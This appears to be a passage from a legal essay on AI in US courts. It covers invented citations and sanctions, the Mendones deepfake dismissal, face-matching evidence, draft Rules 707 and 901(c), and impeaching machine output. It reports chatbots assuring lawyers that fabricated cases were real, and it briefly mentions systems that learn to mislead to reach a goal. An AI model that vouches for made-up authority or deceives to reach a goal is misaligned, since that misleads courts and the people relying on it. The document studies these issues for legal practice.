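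By then the lawyers were explaining their own conduct under oath, which made them witnesses, and Castel tested them as he would any witness. LoDuca had obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Schwartz testified that he thought "F.3d", the standard abbreviation for a series of federal appeals rulings, meant "federal district, third department", then agreed under questioning that it meant the Federal Reporter. Castel did not believe the first answer. Even the original paper was partly sworn, because LoDuca had filed it in a New York state format that includes a declaration under penalty of perjury. Castel still dealt with the fake cases under Rule 11.

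He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He did not make them apologise, reasoning that a forced apology is not sincere. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. He also dismissed Mata's suit, according to Above the Law.

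### A source that vouches for itself

ChatGPT's assurance was no more reliable than Copilot's account of its own reliability in *Weber*, because both were predicted text. An assurance is useful only if a source gives it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes, it is real" for 95 percent of the genuine cases it has supplied and 90 percent of the invented ones. A lawyer who thought a case had a 50 percent chance of existing should raise that to only 51 percent after hearing "yes". A chatbot that searches a legal database before answering could do much better, but then the database is the evidence, and the lawyer can open the case there.

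If Schwartz's later account is right, Avianca had already challenged the cases when ChatGPT replied, so the rule against bolstering a witness whose credibility has not been attacked would not have excluded the reply.

A closer comparison is the limit on repairing a witness's credibility after an attack. Hobbs, the forklift driver, could not rebut a charge of bias by showing that he had repeated his story after applying for the job with the manufacturer. The chatbot had no such motive, but its second answer came from the same model, with the same gaps in its training.

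### The scale of the problem

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI errors. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. The total had reached 1,455 by May 17, 2026 and 2,184 by October 10, growing by about five decisions a day between those two dates.

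Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the October version. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only about 20, or 1.3 percent, involved neither, and that group includes judges and prosecutors as well as experts, so cases like the toxicologist's are a very small part of the recorded total.

That figure counts who used the AI, but lawyers can misstate evidence too. In August 2025, in an employment suit against Costco, Magistrate Judge Vaughan of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ordered a lawyer to explain a brief that misquoted both cases and exhibits. The parties disputed whether the plaintiff had properly delivered her court papers to the company. The brief said that, according to an investigator's report, the process server had made sure to present every required document. The report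 said only that the server had handed over the sets one by one. Because the real report was in the file, Vaughan could compare the brief with it without deciding whether to trust the lawyer.

The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many have no errors or have errors that no one noticed. Of the 587 lawyer entries, 466 list the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified". Courts name ChatGPT most often, but specialist legal products also appear. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may be more accurate.

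Courts impose very different penalties:

- In 158 of the American lawyer entries there is a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. These sums mix fines with orders to pay the other side's fees.
- The largest payment is $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case.
- About one lawyer entry in five records a professional sanction. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.
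- Some lawyers pay nothing. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in San Jose declined to sanction one who had promptly corrected her brief, though he penalised her for cancelling a deposition at the last minute, according to Law360's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026).

Candour seems to help lawyers more than it helped Hancock, the Stanford professor in *Kohls*. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Rule 11 partly explains the difference, because it gives lawyers time to correct a mistake and limits the penalty to what is needed for deterrence. Rule 702 has no similar provisions for experts.

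### What happens to the rest of the brief

Nebraska's highest court has answered this question in two ways within nine months. In *Prososki*, a divorce appeal, the husband's brief repeatedly cited a made-up *Kennedy v. Kennedy* ruling as authority that Nebraska favours joint custody, although state law favours no particular arrangement. The court listed twenty invented, misquoted or misdescribed authorities in the brief. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying, a cracked laptop screen and filing the wrong draft. The court struck the whole brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

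Before dismissing the appeal, the court searched the trial record, out of fairness to the husband, for plain error, meaning an obvious mistake serious enough to damage the fairness of the process. It found none. One judge thought that after that search the court should have affirmed the divorce ruling instead of dismissing the appeal, though the practical result was the same.

On December 4, 2026, the same court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal with two fictitious citations. This time it removed only the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and again referred the lawyer for discipline. She had admitted checking too little but said that nobody used generative AI on that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the cases came from, and the lawyer's duty to check them does not depend on their source. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) criticises a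 commercial tracker for listing the case as an AI incident even though the source was unresolved.

The two rulings are consistent if the response depends on the extent of the fabrication, and the *Prososki* court did stress how widespread the fabrication was. Removing the argument along with the citation also avoids the problem in *Couvrette*, where lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law without support. The judge called this a coverup.

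Other courts simply decide the case. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), a man representing himself in Western Australia cited authorities that did not exist. The court noted this, found no merit in his grounds of appeal and dismissed the appeal without penalising him.

This last approach suits legal argument better than testimony. If Hobbs lied about the mask, the jury may have no other way to learn what he saw. But a correct statement of law remains correct when a careless lawyer cites a fake case for it, and a judge can find the real authority, though this takes up the judge's time and the opponent's. A judge who does one side's research also starts to look less neutral, so refusing to do it makes sense in an ordinary commercial dispute. When the client could lose a child or go to prison through the lawyer's fault, it seems a court should at least search for plain error.

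### People without lawyers, and judges

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, and courts sometimes penalise them heavily. A Missouri appeals court ordered one such litigant to pay $10,000 towards the other side's fees for a brief with 22 fictitious citations. Unlike lawyers, these litigants have no licence to lose, and many have no access to a legal database to check a chatbot's answers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that anyone can use for this.

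Britain has the same pattern on a smaller scale. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred confirmed or suspected cases in October. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), most of this year's cases involve people without legal qualifications, often in employment tribunals. The report was about a senior crown prosecutor who had cited a precedent that did not exist to the High Court.

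Judges have made the mistake too. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

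Parties cannot impeach a judge as they would a witness, or bring a Rule 11 motion against one. They can ask for a correction or appeal, and in the meantime the order binds them. Wingate's corrected order reached the same result as the faulty one. Courts have thus let themselves keep a conclusion and fix its sources, which the judge in *Kohls* did not let Hancock do.

### *Mendones*: a fake witness

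Invented cases mislead a court about the law, but the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, tried to mislead the judge about the facts. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked for judgment without a trial and filed videos that appeared to show a witness, Geri Haas, testifying for them.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had made or altered nine of their exhibits with AI. According to EDRM, another clip of Haas looked genuine, but in two of the suspect videos her face had no expression and the footage looped. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Kolakowski describing the speaker as monotone and "generally robotic". The speaker's mouth also did not match the words. One file's metadata, the technical details stored with a recording, listed an iPhone 6 Plus. Kolakowski pointed out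 that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone, so they could not explain the video's oddities. Metadata is easy to alter, so it was weaker evidence than the looping footage.

In July 2025 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and to explain why she should not end the case and refer them to the district attorney, as eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports. On September 9 she dismissed the suit with prejudice as a terminating sanction, finding that they had intentionally submitted false testimony. She wrote that the sanction would show that the court has "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes as evidence (Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025)). The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the video was AI-made,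 and she refused on November 6, according to Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*.

Dismissal goes further than the maxim about lying witnesses, because it threw out the genuine clip and every honest part of the plaintiffs' claim. There are good reasons to be harsher here than with a fake citation. If the injured worker produced a fake video of Hobbs admitting that he saw a mask, the judge could not go to a law library to find out what Hobbs had really said. If nobody noticed the fake, it could decide the case. Federal judges would have to catch it with the ordinary rules on authenticity, because a special rule for deepfakes exists only in draft.

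Excluding the videos and continuing the case would also have deterred nobody, because a party who expected to lose without a fake would risk nothing by trying one. And the penalty fell on the people who had filed the videos. In *Prososki*, by contrast, the husband lost his appeal over a brief his lawyer wrote, and in *LeDoux* the client's remaining claims failed after her lawyer put false citations into the experts' reports.

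## AI output offered without an expert

In *Mendones*, the plaintiffs passed off AI-made videos as footage of a real witness. A party can also openly offer an AI system's answer as the output of a program. This doesn't deceive the court, but the answer may still be wrong. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on the answer. Otherwise, no federal rule clearly requires the judge to check whether the program is reliable.

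Suppose someone steals controlled chemicals from the solvent factory at night, and a camera over the loading door records a blurred face. An investigator uploads the image to a face-matching program, which compares it with 50,000 identity photographs and returns the name of a former employee, Dunn, with a score of 92 out of 100. Federal prosecutors charge Dunn. The investigator does not know how the program works, and the prosecutors do not plan to call a witness who does.

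The score may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the program wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons, a search through 50,000 photographs will produce about five false matches on average, whether or not the thief's photograph is among them. The jury needs figures like these, but the investigator cannot supply them.

### Why the output is not hearsay

Dunn's lawyer might object that the match is hearsay. The federal definition covers only a person's assertions, and in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker generated by a computer program fell outside it. Border Patrol agents had arrested a man near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said the agents had strayed into Mexico and arrested him there. One agent had recorded the location of the arrest on a handheld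 GPS device. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image in which a digital marker labelled with those coordinates appeared on the American side.

No witness explained how the marker got onto the image. The appeals court took judicial notice that Google Earth adds such a marker automatically when a user types in coordinates, accepting this without proof because anyone could readily check it. Judge Kozinski reasoned that the program had made the assertion, so it was not hearsay, and the defendant's right to confront witnesses did not apply to it either. If a person had placed the marker by hand and typed the label, it would have been hearsay. Kozinski recognised that machines can malfunction and people can tamper with them, but he left those dangers to the rules on authentication, which the defendant had not invoked.

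California's highest court took a similar view of red-light cameras in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). It held that the photographs and the data printed on them were not hearsay, and that a police investigator familiar with the system could authenticate them.

Anyone can verify the marker by typing the same coordinates into another map. There is no such check for a face match, yet the hearsay rule treats the two alike.

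AI output can still contain hearsay from people. The program returned Dunn's name only because a clerk had attached it to his photograph, and the clerk's label is a human assertion. Prosecutors would need a hearsay exception for the label, probably the one for public records. If a chatbot searches the web and repeats a newspaper's claim that Dunn was at the factory, that claim is still hearsay.

Bellin, who gave the example of an officer quoting ChatGPT, turns to hearsay law in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, he thinks the existing rules can mostly handle forgeries and experts who use AI, but leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts. One way to close it would be to widen the definition of hearsay to include AI output, so that the hearsay ban would apply without a hearing on reliability. But courts would then need new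 exceptions to keep using breath tests and speed cameras. Many of the existing exceptions would not help, because they rest on reasons why a person would tell the truth, such as speaking in the shock of an accident.

### How little authentication requires

Rule 901(b)(9) calls for evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result", but the judge applies the lenient standard for authenticity. The investigator might testify that her office has used the program for three years and made many arrests with it. Some judges would accept that, although an arrest does not show that the match was correct.

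The prosecutors might not need the investigator. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party authenticate the record of an electronic process with a written certificate from a qualified person, after giving the other side notice. According to the rulemakers' note to that rule, which Furman quotes, the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. However, it is difficult to find a rule that would support the objection.

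Rule 602 requires a witness to have personal knowledge, but the investigator knows what appeared on her screen. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but she would be reporting the program's conclusion, not her own. Dunn's best argument is probably Rule 403, because jurors may give a number from a computer more weight than it deserves. But Rule 403 favours admission and puts the burden on him, and the judge may never ask for an error rate. Rule 702 would instead make the prosecutors prove that the method was reliable.

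### Whom a defendant may confront

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against" them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally may not use an absent person's testimonial statement, roughly one made to serve as evidence, unless the person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine that person. The right does not apply in civil cases, so the injured worker could not rely on it.

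In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a laboratory analyst named Caylor had certified that a driver's blood contained 0.21 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres. By the trial, Caylor was on unpaid leave, and prosecutors called a colleague who had not observed the test. The state's highest court allowed this, reasoning that Caylor had merely copied down a machine's result. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Caylor had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken and that he had followed the laboratory's procedure, and the driver had a right to question him about those statements.

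*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) dealt with a way around that ruling. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so a substitute read her notes and gave what he called his own independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that when an expert relays an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and the statements support it only if they are true, they are being offered as evidence of their truth. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

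A survey of later cases for Furman's committee found that courts disagree on whether an expert may rely on such notes without revealing them to the jury, and that most seem to think *Smith* forbids it. Forbidding it would conflict with Rule 703, which lets experts rely on inadmissible material. The committee expects the Supreme Court to resolve the question and has put off any change to the rule.

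Neither case decides what happens when no human analyst makes a statement. Justice Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion in *Bullcoming* that the state had not offered a machine's printout alone. Lower courts have generally held that raw machine output is not any person's testimonial statement. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the federal appeals court in Richmond let a laboratory director testify based on machine data from a driver's blood, although the technicians who ran the machines did not testify. In *Wakefield*, the New York case on DNA software, the program's developer testified, and the defendant argued that he had a right to confront the program's source code. The state's highest court rejected the argument.

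In Dunn's case, the investigator chose the image, engineers designed the program, other people labelled the photographs used to train it, and a clerk attached his name to one of the 50,000. If the investigator signs a report on how she ran the search, *Bullcoming* gives Dunn a strong claim to question her. He has no similar claim to question the engineers, who know more than she does about why the program chose his face, because they made no statement about him.

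This gives prosecutors an incentive to automate. If a laboratory replaces an analyst like Caylor with a system that tests the sample and writes the report, there may be no human statement left for the defendant to challenge.

Certificates under Rule 902(13) might be more vulnerable. Capra, the committee's reporter, told its members that every federal appeals court has rejected confrontation challenges to similar certificates for business records, as long as they only authenticate an existing record. A certificate that a face-matching program gives accurate results goes further, because someone writes it for the trial on a point the defendant disputes. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that analysts who certify that a substance is cocaine must face cross-examination, and Dunn could argue that the same rule applies in his case.

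### Draft Rule 707 as published

Furman's committee proposed Rule 707 to close the gap and published it for comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met that rule's four reliability requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". Under the draft, Dunn's prosecutors would have had to show that the program was probably reliable and that it worked properly on this blurred image.

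The committee chose a new rule because it had amended Rule 702 only two years earlier and did not want to insert a special provision on machines into a rule for all experts. It voted eight to one to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department opposed. The members did not assume they would adopt it and wanted comments partly to learn whether any rule was necessary.

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The minutes do not classify the other two. An agenda from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives a total of more than 70 comments, presumably because some arrived late. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reports that several of the five witnesses at the January 15 public hearing raised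 concerns.

Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative, told the committee in May that parties were not yet offering AI output without experts. Her department opposes Rule 707 because judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, replied that defenders were seeing such evidence now. Owens's position is more convincing. If no rule gives lawyers a good ground for objecting, few will object, and there will be few rulings to find. Rule 611 also leaves the decision to each judge, so one could require an expert in Dunn's case while another did not.

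Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term for the rule, since it could include faxes, emails and the contents of a phone. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, whose software copies data from phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but using an AI tool to infer the key contacts from that copy is expert work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording is sensible because the risk comes from the inference.

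The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) approved of the committee's aims but urged it to reject the draft, arguing that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Some other critics feared that a rule for AI output without an expert would become a way to avoid hiring one. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about current law, but more lawyers might try it once a rule set out the steps. Whether the rule would let in more bad evidence depends on how strictly judges would apply its requirements.

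In testimony published by U.S. Courts, a witness objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. Capra replied that separate standards for AI output would cause trouble whenever an expert relied on AI, because the output would have to meet one test and the expert's opinion another. Capra's argument is convincing, and the committee could address much of the witness's concern by explaining in the note what the four requirements mean for software.

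According to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026), critics also warned that the rule could cause too much satellite litigation, meaning side disputes about whether to admit the evidence. Some of these disputes are unavoidable, because a judge cannot check reliability without hearing argument about it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in February. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* summarises the college's view that AI output often works like expert testimony, so parties should not be able to use it to avoid the safeguards for experts.

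The cost of an expert can also hurt either side. An individual suing a company may have one useful piece of AI output and no money for an expert to defend it. But a defendant like Dunn, who may have no money either, benefits if the prosecutors have to find the expert.

### The May 2026 redraft

For the meeting on May 7, 2026, Capra prepared three versions that differed on when a party needs an expert. One always required an expert to establish reliability. Another also required an expert at trial, so that the other side had someone to cross-examine. The committee preferred the third, which normally requires an expert but allows exceptions.

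| Part of the redraft | What it provides | What it would mean for the match with Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| (a) General rules | The party offering AI output without an expert must establish that it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them | Prosecutors must show that the program works on blurred night images as well as on clear photographs |
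| (b) Establishing admissibility | The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but the judge may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances" | The investigator's testimony would almost never be enough |
| (c) Notice | The party must give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond | Dunn's lawyer has time to find an expert |
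| (d) Judicial notice | The rule does not apply to facts that a judge may accept without proof | Prosecutors could still use Google Maps to show how far Dunn lives from the factory |
| (e) Definition | AI means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set | Face matching clearly counts |

Part (b) normally requires an expert, which addresses critics' fear that parties would use Rule 707 to avoid experts. But jurors may still not hear from one. Roth understood "provide" to mean that the expert need not testify in every case, since parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions to the judge in a sworn statement. Dunn's jury might therefore hear only the investigator's testimony and the score. Capra's strictest version would have prevented that. The case for it is strong in criminal trials, where the defendant may have no right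 to confront anyone who understands the program.

Part (b) makes an exception for other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. "Exceptional" seems the wrong word for such proof, because good validation studies should become common as developers and independent laboratories test more systems. Capra himself expects experts to become less necessary for some AI output.

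Part (e) takes its definition from a 2020 statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The definition is broad enough to cover an ordinary statistical program that forecasts sales, so it may cause some of the same problems as the term "machine-generated". The rule's other requirements would limit those problems, since it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Shapiro pointed out that the Justice Department uses a different definition, and she thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect accepted technologies.

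The redraft drops the exemption for simple scientific instruments, which many commenters had found vague. Roth also asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be needed.

In the accompanying note, the committee expects judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
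- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

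These questions would give Dunn's lawyer much more to work with than Rule 403. The program's makers may have tested it on well-lit passport photographs of office workers, and those tests would be weak evidence of its accuracy at a dark loading door. The question about access matters because some companies refuse to let outsiders test their software.

The note also deals with systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that such a system fails the test, but the party offering its output may overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained it and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. The note briefly covers impeachment and jury instructions too.

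### The decision to wait

The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft. Judge Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, had suggested that technical experts and practising lawyers examine it first. All the members agreed to consider Rule 707 and a possible rule on deepfakes at their fall meeting.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. If the Standing Committee approved publication in June 2027, the comment period would run into early 2028, and with the usual approvals the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. The program that picked out Dunn will probably have been replaced several times by then.

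Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, wanted the fall meeting to reconsider basic questions of reliability, authentication and procedure. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, LCJ treated the need for either rule as an open question and asked that any rule be workable for companies as technology changes.

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and has not yet released the redraft for public comment. Bellin's abstract treats the published version as dead, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported this fall that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The article attributes this to concern about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking, and the difficulty of defining AI. If officials shelve the project, individual judges will have to decide whether evidence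 like the match with Dunn needs an expert.

### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

The Boston meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which raise disputes over authenticity. Dunn might say, for example, that someone fabricated the camera footage itself. Under the current rules, the court would probably still let the jury see the footage if a witness recognised the loading door and the man in it, even if Dunn had good evidence that it was fake.

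The working draft of Rule 901(c) would change that. Dunn would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that someone had fabricated the footage, in whole or in part, with generative AI. If he did, the prosecutors would have to persuade the judge that the footage was more likely than not authentic. He could still dispute it in front of the jury.

Members of the committee disagree about whether courts need the rule. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only 15 of the 931 judges who responded (about 1.6 percent) had encountered a deepfake challenge. That figure leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to another person's indictment. The committee learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in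 the survey. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

Shapiro asked how anyone could make the initial showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, added weight to that question in Boston when she said that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported a similar warning from Meta. Capra answers that a challenger can use evidence from outside the image, such as missing metadata, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the recording, or the other side's known use of AI tools. Such evidence could expose some forgeries, but a careful forger could avoid leaving most of it.

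Some critics think courts can manage without a new rule. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts already have the tools to deal with deepfakes, and she still held that view in a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026). Courts have handled forged signatures for centuries, but Furman replies that deepfakes are much easier to make, harder to detect and, because they are video or audio, harder for jurors to put out of their minds.

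### State rules

Most criminal trials take place in state courts, and the states have not agreed on an approach. Louisiana acted early with a 2025 law that requires lawyers in civil cases to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. Lawyers face penalties if they offer evidence they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated. The law is aimed at deepfakes, so it would do little about a genuine printout of an unreliable match, since a lawyer could confirm that the program had identified Dunn without knowing how often it is wrong.

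States that follow *Frye* have another option. An agenda by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cites two state cases, *State v. Puloka* and *Weber*, in which judges found that the relevant field did not generally accept the AI-generated evidence. In *Puloka*, a 2024 murder case in Washington State, the defence wanted to show a phone video that its expert had enhanced with AI software. Both cases involved experts, but in *Weber* Judge Schopf called for a *Frye* hearing on AI-generated evidence in general. Other judges could do the same when there is no expert, and Dunn's lawyer could then demand proof that specialists accept the program for this use.

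That would still leave Dunn worse off in one respect than under the federal redraft. Specialists might accept face matching as a way to find suspects while knowing that it often picks the wrong person from a poor image. A judge who asked only about general acceptance could therefore miss the error rate that matters in Dunn's case.

Canada may have written rules sooner. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and that it expected to have the text ready in November 2026. The rules would apply to civil cases, so a defendant in Dunn's position in Ontario could not rely on them.

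## Which impeachment rules can be applied to a machine

Suppose the judge lets the jury see the match between Dunn and the face on the factory's camera. Dunn's lawyer then has to persuade the jurors not to trust it. If Hobbs, the forklift driver, had picked Dunn out, the lawyer could ask him about his eyesight, his job application, his insurance conviction and what he first told the police. Nobody can question the face-matching program this way, but some of these attacks have useful equivalents for machines.

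In *Machine Testimony* (Yale Law Journal, 2017), Roth looked for machine equivalents of impeachment rules. She argues that some machine output depends on the credibility of its source, much as testimony does, and that the other side should be able to impeach it.

### Three dangers in machine output

A human witness may be insincere, see badly, forget or speak unclearly. A machine has no feelings to hide, but Roth describes three ways in which its output can mislead jurors, which she calls "black box dangers":

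- **Falsehood by design.** Someone may build a machine to give false results, as Volkswagen engineers did with software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A system can also learn to mislead because this helps it reach a goal. In a 2009 experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress signals that showed other robots where it was.
- **Unclear expression.** A medical program might report that someone "most likely" died of a particular condition, and jurors would not know how certain it has to be before it prints those words. A thermometer next to an air-conditioning vent measures the air around it correctly but misleads anyone who takes the reading for the whole room.
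- **Analytical error.** The code, the assumptions, the training data or the input may be wrong. A breath-test machine estimates the alcohol in a driver's blood by applying a fixed ratio to the alcohol in the breath, and some defence experts think the true ratio varies considerably between people. If the driver has just vomited, alcohol left in the mouth can also distort the result.

Dunn's score of 92 out of 100 is an example of unclear expression. It measures only how similar two images are, on a scale the developer chose, but jurors may read it as a 92 percent chance that he is the thief.

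Not all machine evidence raises these dangers. An email program passes on a person's assertion, so jurors need to judge the sender, not the software. A microscope is a tool because the examiner who looks through it makes the claim. If a party offers a printout only to prove that the printer had ink, jurors need not believe anything printed on it. Roth stresses that these distinctions depend on how a party uses the output, not on how complicated the machine is.

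The dangers do arise when a party offers a machine's claim as true. Her list of such machines includes cameras, basic scientific instruments, computerised business records, software built for litigation, and advanced AI. Some machines are hard to classify. Automatic transcription passes on a speaker's words when it works well, but if the speaker has a strong accent, part of the text may be the software's guess. A chatbot transcript can contain both a person's words and a machine's claims, since the toxicologist wrote the questions and the model produced the references.

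Roth would have lawmakers consider standards for designing and operating machines, access for the other side before trial, a reliability test like the one for experts, and impeachment at trial. For some machines, she would add jury instructions or require supporting evidence. She does not want a general ban on risky machine evidence, like the one on hearsay, because she thinks it would be hard to draft and would keep out some very accurate output, including Google Earth's.

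### Whether a person is the real witness

Some lawyers and scholars reject the idea of machine credibility because they think a machine's output is really a statement by its programmer or operator. The argument appeals to defendants, since it would keep the output out of court unless that person testified. In *United States v. Washington*, the defendant argued that the data from his blood test were statements by the technicians who ran the machine. The appeals court rejected this because the technicians knew nothing about the blood except what the machine had printed.

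Roth adds that programmers often cannot predict what complex software will do, especially if it learns from data. She compares a programmer to the professor who supervised an expert's doctorate. The professor influenced the expert's opinions, but nobody expects the professor to testify too.

Other lawyers would treat the output as a physical object. Jurors can draw their own conclusions from a bloodstained knife, but they cannot tell whether the number 92 is right by looking at it, so they have to decide whether to rely on the program.

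A sceptic could accept all this and still say that "credibility" is just another word for reliability, which Rule 702 already covers. Much of what credibility means for a person, such as honesty and respect for the oath, has no counterpart in software. Roth answers a similar objection, that machines do not think, by saying that the label is worth using if it helps juries reach accurate decisions.

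Impeachment helps when two programs both pass the reliability test but disagree. In a New York murder case against Oral Hillary, a DNA program called STRmix included him as a possible contributor to a mixed sample, but another, TrueAllele, did not. Courts in many places had accepted both programs. A ruling that each is reliable enough to use would not help a jury decide which result to believe.

### The legal basis for attacking a machine

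The federal impeachment rules refer to witnesses, and a witness has to be a person, so Roth thinks lawmakers would need to modify the rules slightly. But Rule 104(e) already preserves a party's right to present evidence about the weight or credibility of "other evidence", which is broad enough to include a program's output. Dunn's lawyer can prove that the program makes mistakes the same way as any other relevant fact.

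A lawyer can use documents more freely against an AI system than against a human witness. Rule 608(b) stops a lawyer from using documents to prove that a witness once lied on a job application, but that ban protects only witnesses. The main obstacle to using a document that shows an AI system once matched the wrong person is Rule 403, under which a judge might exclude the document because it would waste time or mislead the jury.

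In May 2026, Furman's committee recognised in its draft note to Rule 707 that AI output may be harder to attack than a human expert's opinion. It suggested that the other side could use reports, data and expert testimony, or show "prior inconsistencies or specific contradiction, akin to Rule 806". Rule 806 covers absent declarants, and a program's output is much like the deposition Hobbs gave before he died, because the jury has the statement but nobody can question its source.

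The note has no legal force because the committee has not adopted the rule. It lists bias in the underlying data or formulas among the problems with AI. Its passage on attacking the output does not mention bias or capacity, though the passage's reference to reports and data would probably cover evidence of a program's limits.

### Bias

The people who create a program can have a reason to favour one side, and Roth would let the opposing party prove it. If one party paid a developer to build a DNA program for its case, jurors should know about the payment even if the developer never testifies. Most developers have only a general interest in selling their product, which is much weaker evidence that a particular result is wrong.

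A party can also create bias by choosing among programs. According to Roth, the prosecutor in Hillary's case shopped around until she found a program that would include him. Suppose a prosecutor tries five programs, each with a 2 percent chance of wrongly including an innocent suspect. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one includes the suspect is nearly 10 percent. Jurors who hear only about the program that included the suspect will underestimate the risk, so they should also hear about the others.

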